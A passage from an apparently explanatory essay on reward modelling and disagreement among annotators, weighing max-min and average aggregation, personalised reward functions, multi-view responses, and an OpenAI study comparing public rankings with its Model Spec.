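| Benefit to 20% of people | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average benefit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Benefit to the worse-off group | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

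A reward model trained on everybody's choices would favour the concise response, which 80% of people prefer to both alternatives. The max-min rule favours the response with the list. A single score could also favour the list if the developer knew how much each group benefited and scored that response highest. The conflict between groups therefore rules out some ways of fitting a single score, but it doesn't rule out using one.

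Shirali and colleagues object to the max-min rule because comparisons can't determine which group is worse off. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of its choices. Suppose one group's rewards are 2 for A and 0 for B, and another's are 0 for A and 1 for B. Adding 5 to the first group's rewards makes the second group worse off with either response, so the max-min rule picks B. If 5 is added to the second group's rewards instead, the rule picks A. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives the same ranking whatever the constants are, and they recommend the ordinary average.

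This is a good objection to applying the max-min rule to comparisons alone, but developers can also ask people which responses they find acceptable, as the study by Chua and colleagues did with its Malaysian participants. These judgments provide a common reference point that comparisons lack. A developer could then reject any response that most members of any one group find unacceptable, and use the average to choose among the rest. The average also assumes that one unit of benefit means the same for everyone, which comparisons can't confirm.

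Matching the population's overall choices doesn't ensure that a model represents each group accurately either. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two rates is off by 60 percentage points for each group but still matches the overall rate of 50%.

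### From measured conflict to the case against one reward

Measured disagreement supports the conclusion that one reward is inadequate only with several further premises:

1. Annotators choose differently when they judge the same responses. Shared prompts establish this directly.
2. They would make the same choices again. This needs repeated answers, which most datasets lack.
3. Their choices reflect what they want from a chatbot. Some contested comparisons instead involve unclear requests or errors that one annotator missed.
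4. No single score fitted to those choices can do what the developer wants. For choice frequencies, this requires at least three responses whose log odds do not add up. For average benefit, it requires the more popular response to have the lower average. For groups, it requires the highest-scoring response to be unacceptable to some of them.
5. The developer has to give everyone the same response, and to choose it by that score alone.
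6. The developer ought to pursue the aim that the score fails to meet.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, but a high disagreement rate alone does not support any of the others. The fourth premise can be true for one aim and false for another, so anyone making the argument has to specify the aim. The argument is most convincing when the same people repeatedly give the same conflicting answers and some of them find the highest-scoring response unacceptable. Most replies address the last two premises, about what developers can do and what they should do.

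### Compromise

A single rule may be a legitimate compromise even if it matches nobody's preferences exactly. Laws and public services apply one rule to people who disagree, and a chatbot often has to do the same because it knows too little about each user. Shirali and colleagues add that a shared standard may be preferable where a widely accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

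Whether Borda counts are a good compromise is disputed. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda counts favour responses that no group strongly objects to, but critics reply that this rewards blandness. With only two candidate responses, there is no compromise response to choose, and Borda counts follow the majority. Developers seldom choose this rule on purpose, since it comes with the Bradley–Terry loss. Halpern and colleagues therefore argue that standard training settles conflicts between values while obscuring how. A developer who defends the result as a fair compromise should be able to explain why this rule is fairer than the alternatives.

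### Scores that depend on the user

A reward function can take information about the user as an input, along with the prompt and response. It can then give the concise necklace answer a high score for one person and a low score for another. The claim that one reward function can't represent a divided population is therefore true only of functions that ignore who the user is.

Such a function works only if the developer can find out what each user wants. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a chatbot told to represent a demographic group may produce a stereotype. Asking users directly about length or format avoids this problem, but many users won't bother to answer.

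Personalisation also has limits that more data would not remove. Zhang, Milli and colleagues do not recommend steering chatbots towards every preference, and describe the ability to represent diverse preferences as an intermediate step. A personal setting can't satisfy people who object to what a chatbot tells others.

### Responses that present several views

One response can sometimes serve people who disagree by including more than one of their positions. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of whether a city should expand car-free streets. A chatbot could present the case for expanding them widely, for expanding them with exemptions, and for leaving access as it is. If most people on each side prefer this response to one that takes a single side, even an ordinary reward model would learn to favour it.

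Presenting several views in one response works better for questions than for requests. A chatbot can't both write something and refuse to write it, and an answer that covers every view doesn't help someone who wanted a short one. The developer also has to decide which views to include. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking that people actually hold the views a chatbot presents, since a response can be varied without covering any group's real position.

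Another option is to vary the answer, so that if 60% of a population prefers the concise response, the chatbot gives it 60% of the time. This reproduces the population's choices, but a random user would get the answer they prefer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if the chatbot always answered concisely. Matching frequencies makes more sense when a researcher uses the model to estimate public opinion than when a person wants an answer.

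### Defaults that should not follow votes

Some behaviour should not depend on what most annotators prefer. If 60% of people prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, representing that preference more accurately would make the chatbot worse. Annotators may also favour a response that harms people who were not asked, such as the target of a harassing message. Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that every lasting disagreement deserves to be preserved.

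However, this reply could excuse a developer from listening to anyone. The reply is strongest when the developer can give a reason that does not depend on taste, such as a factual error or a risk to others. Such reasons do not apply to disagreements about how long an answer about a necklace should be.

### How OpenAI used its results

In a 2025 study, OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. It had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, follow the Spec to rank the same four responses that participants had ranked. OpenAI reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

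The 80% agreement rate could mean that everyone agrees with the ranker on 80% of judgments, or that 80% of people always agree with it and 20% never do. The Spec would have a much stronger claim to be a fair compromise in the first case than in the second. Some of the agreement may also come from the ranker's training, because OpenAI had previously trained the model with data related to human preferences, so the comparison doesn't test the Spec alone.

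OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. Its reviewers considered matters that the rankings could not capture, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. Participants had judged individual responses without having to weigh such risks. These risks are a reasonable ground for overriding a vote, although doing so leaves the final decision with the company.

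OpenAI also concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and it used the study to update a single set of defaults. A minority view was therefore unlikely to change the Spec, however strongly people held it. OpenAI acknowledges that on some disagreements "no single default will satisfy everyone". It presents personalisation as part of the answer and suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults for people with different values.

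OpenAI did not show its final proposals to the participants, so it is unknown whether the people who disagreed with the original Spec would find the new defaults more acceptable.
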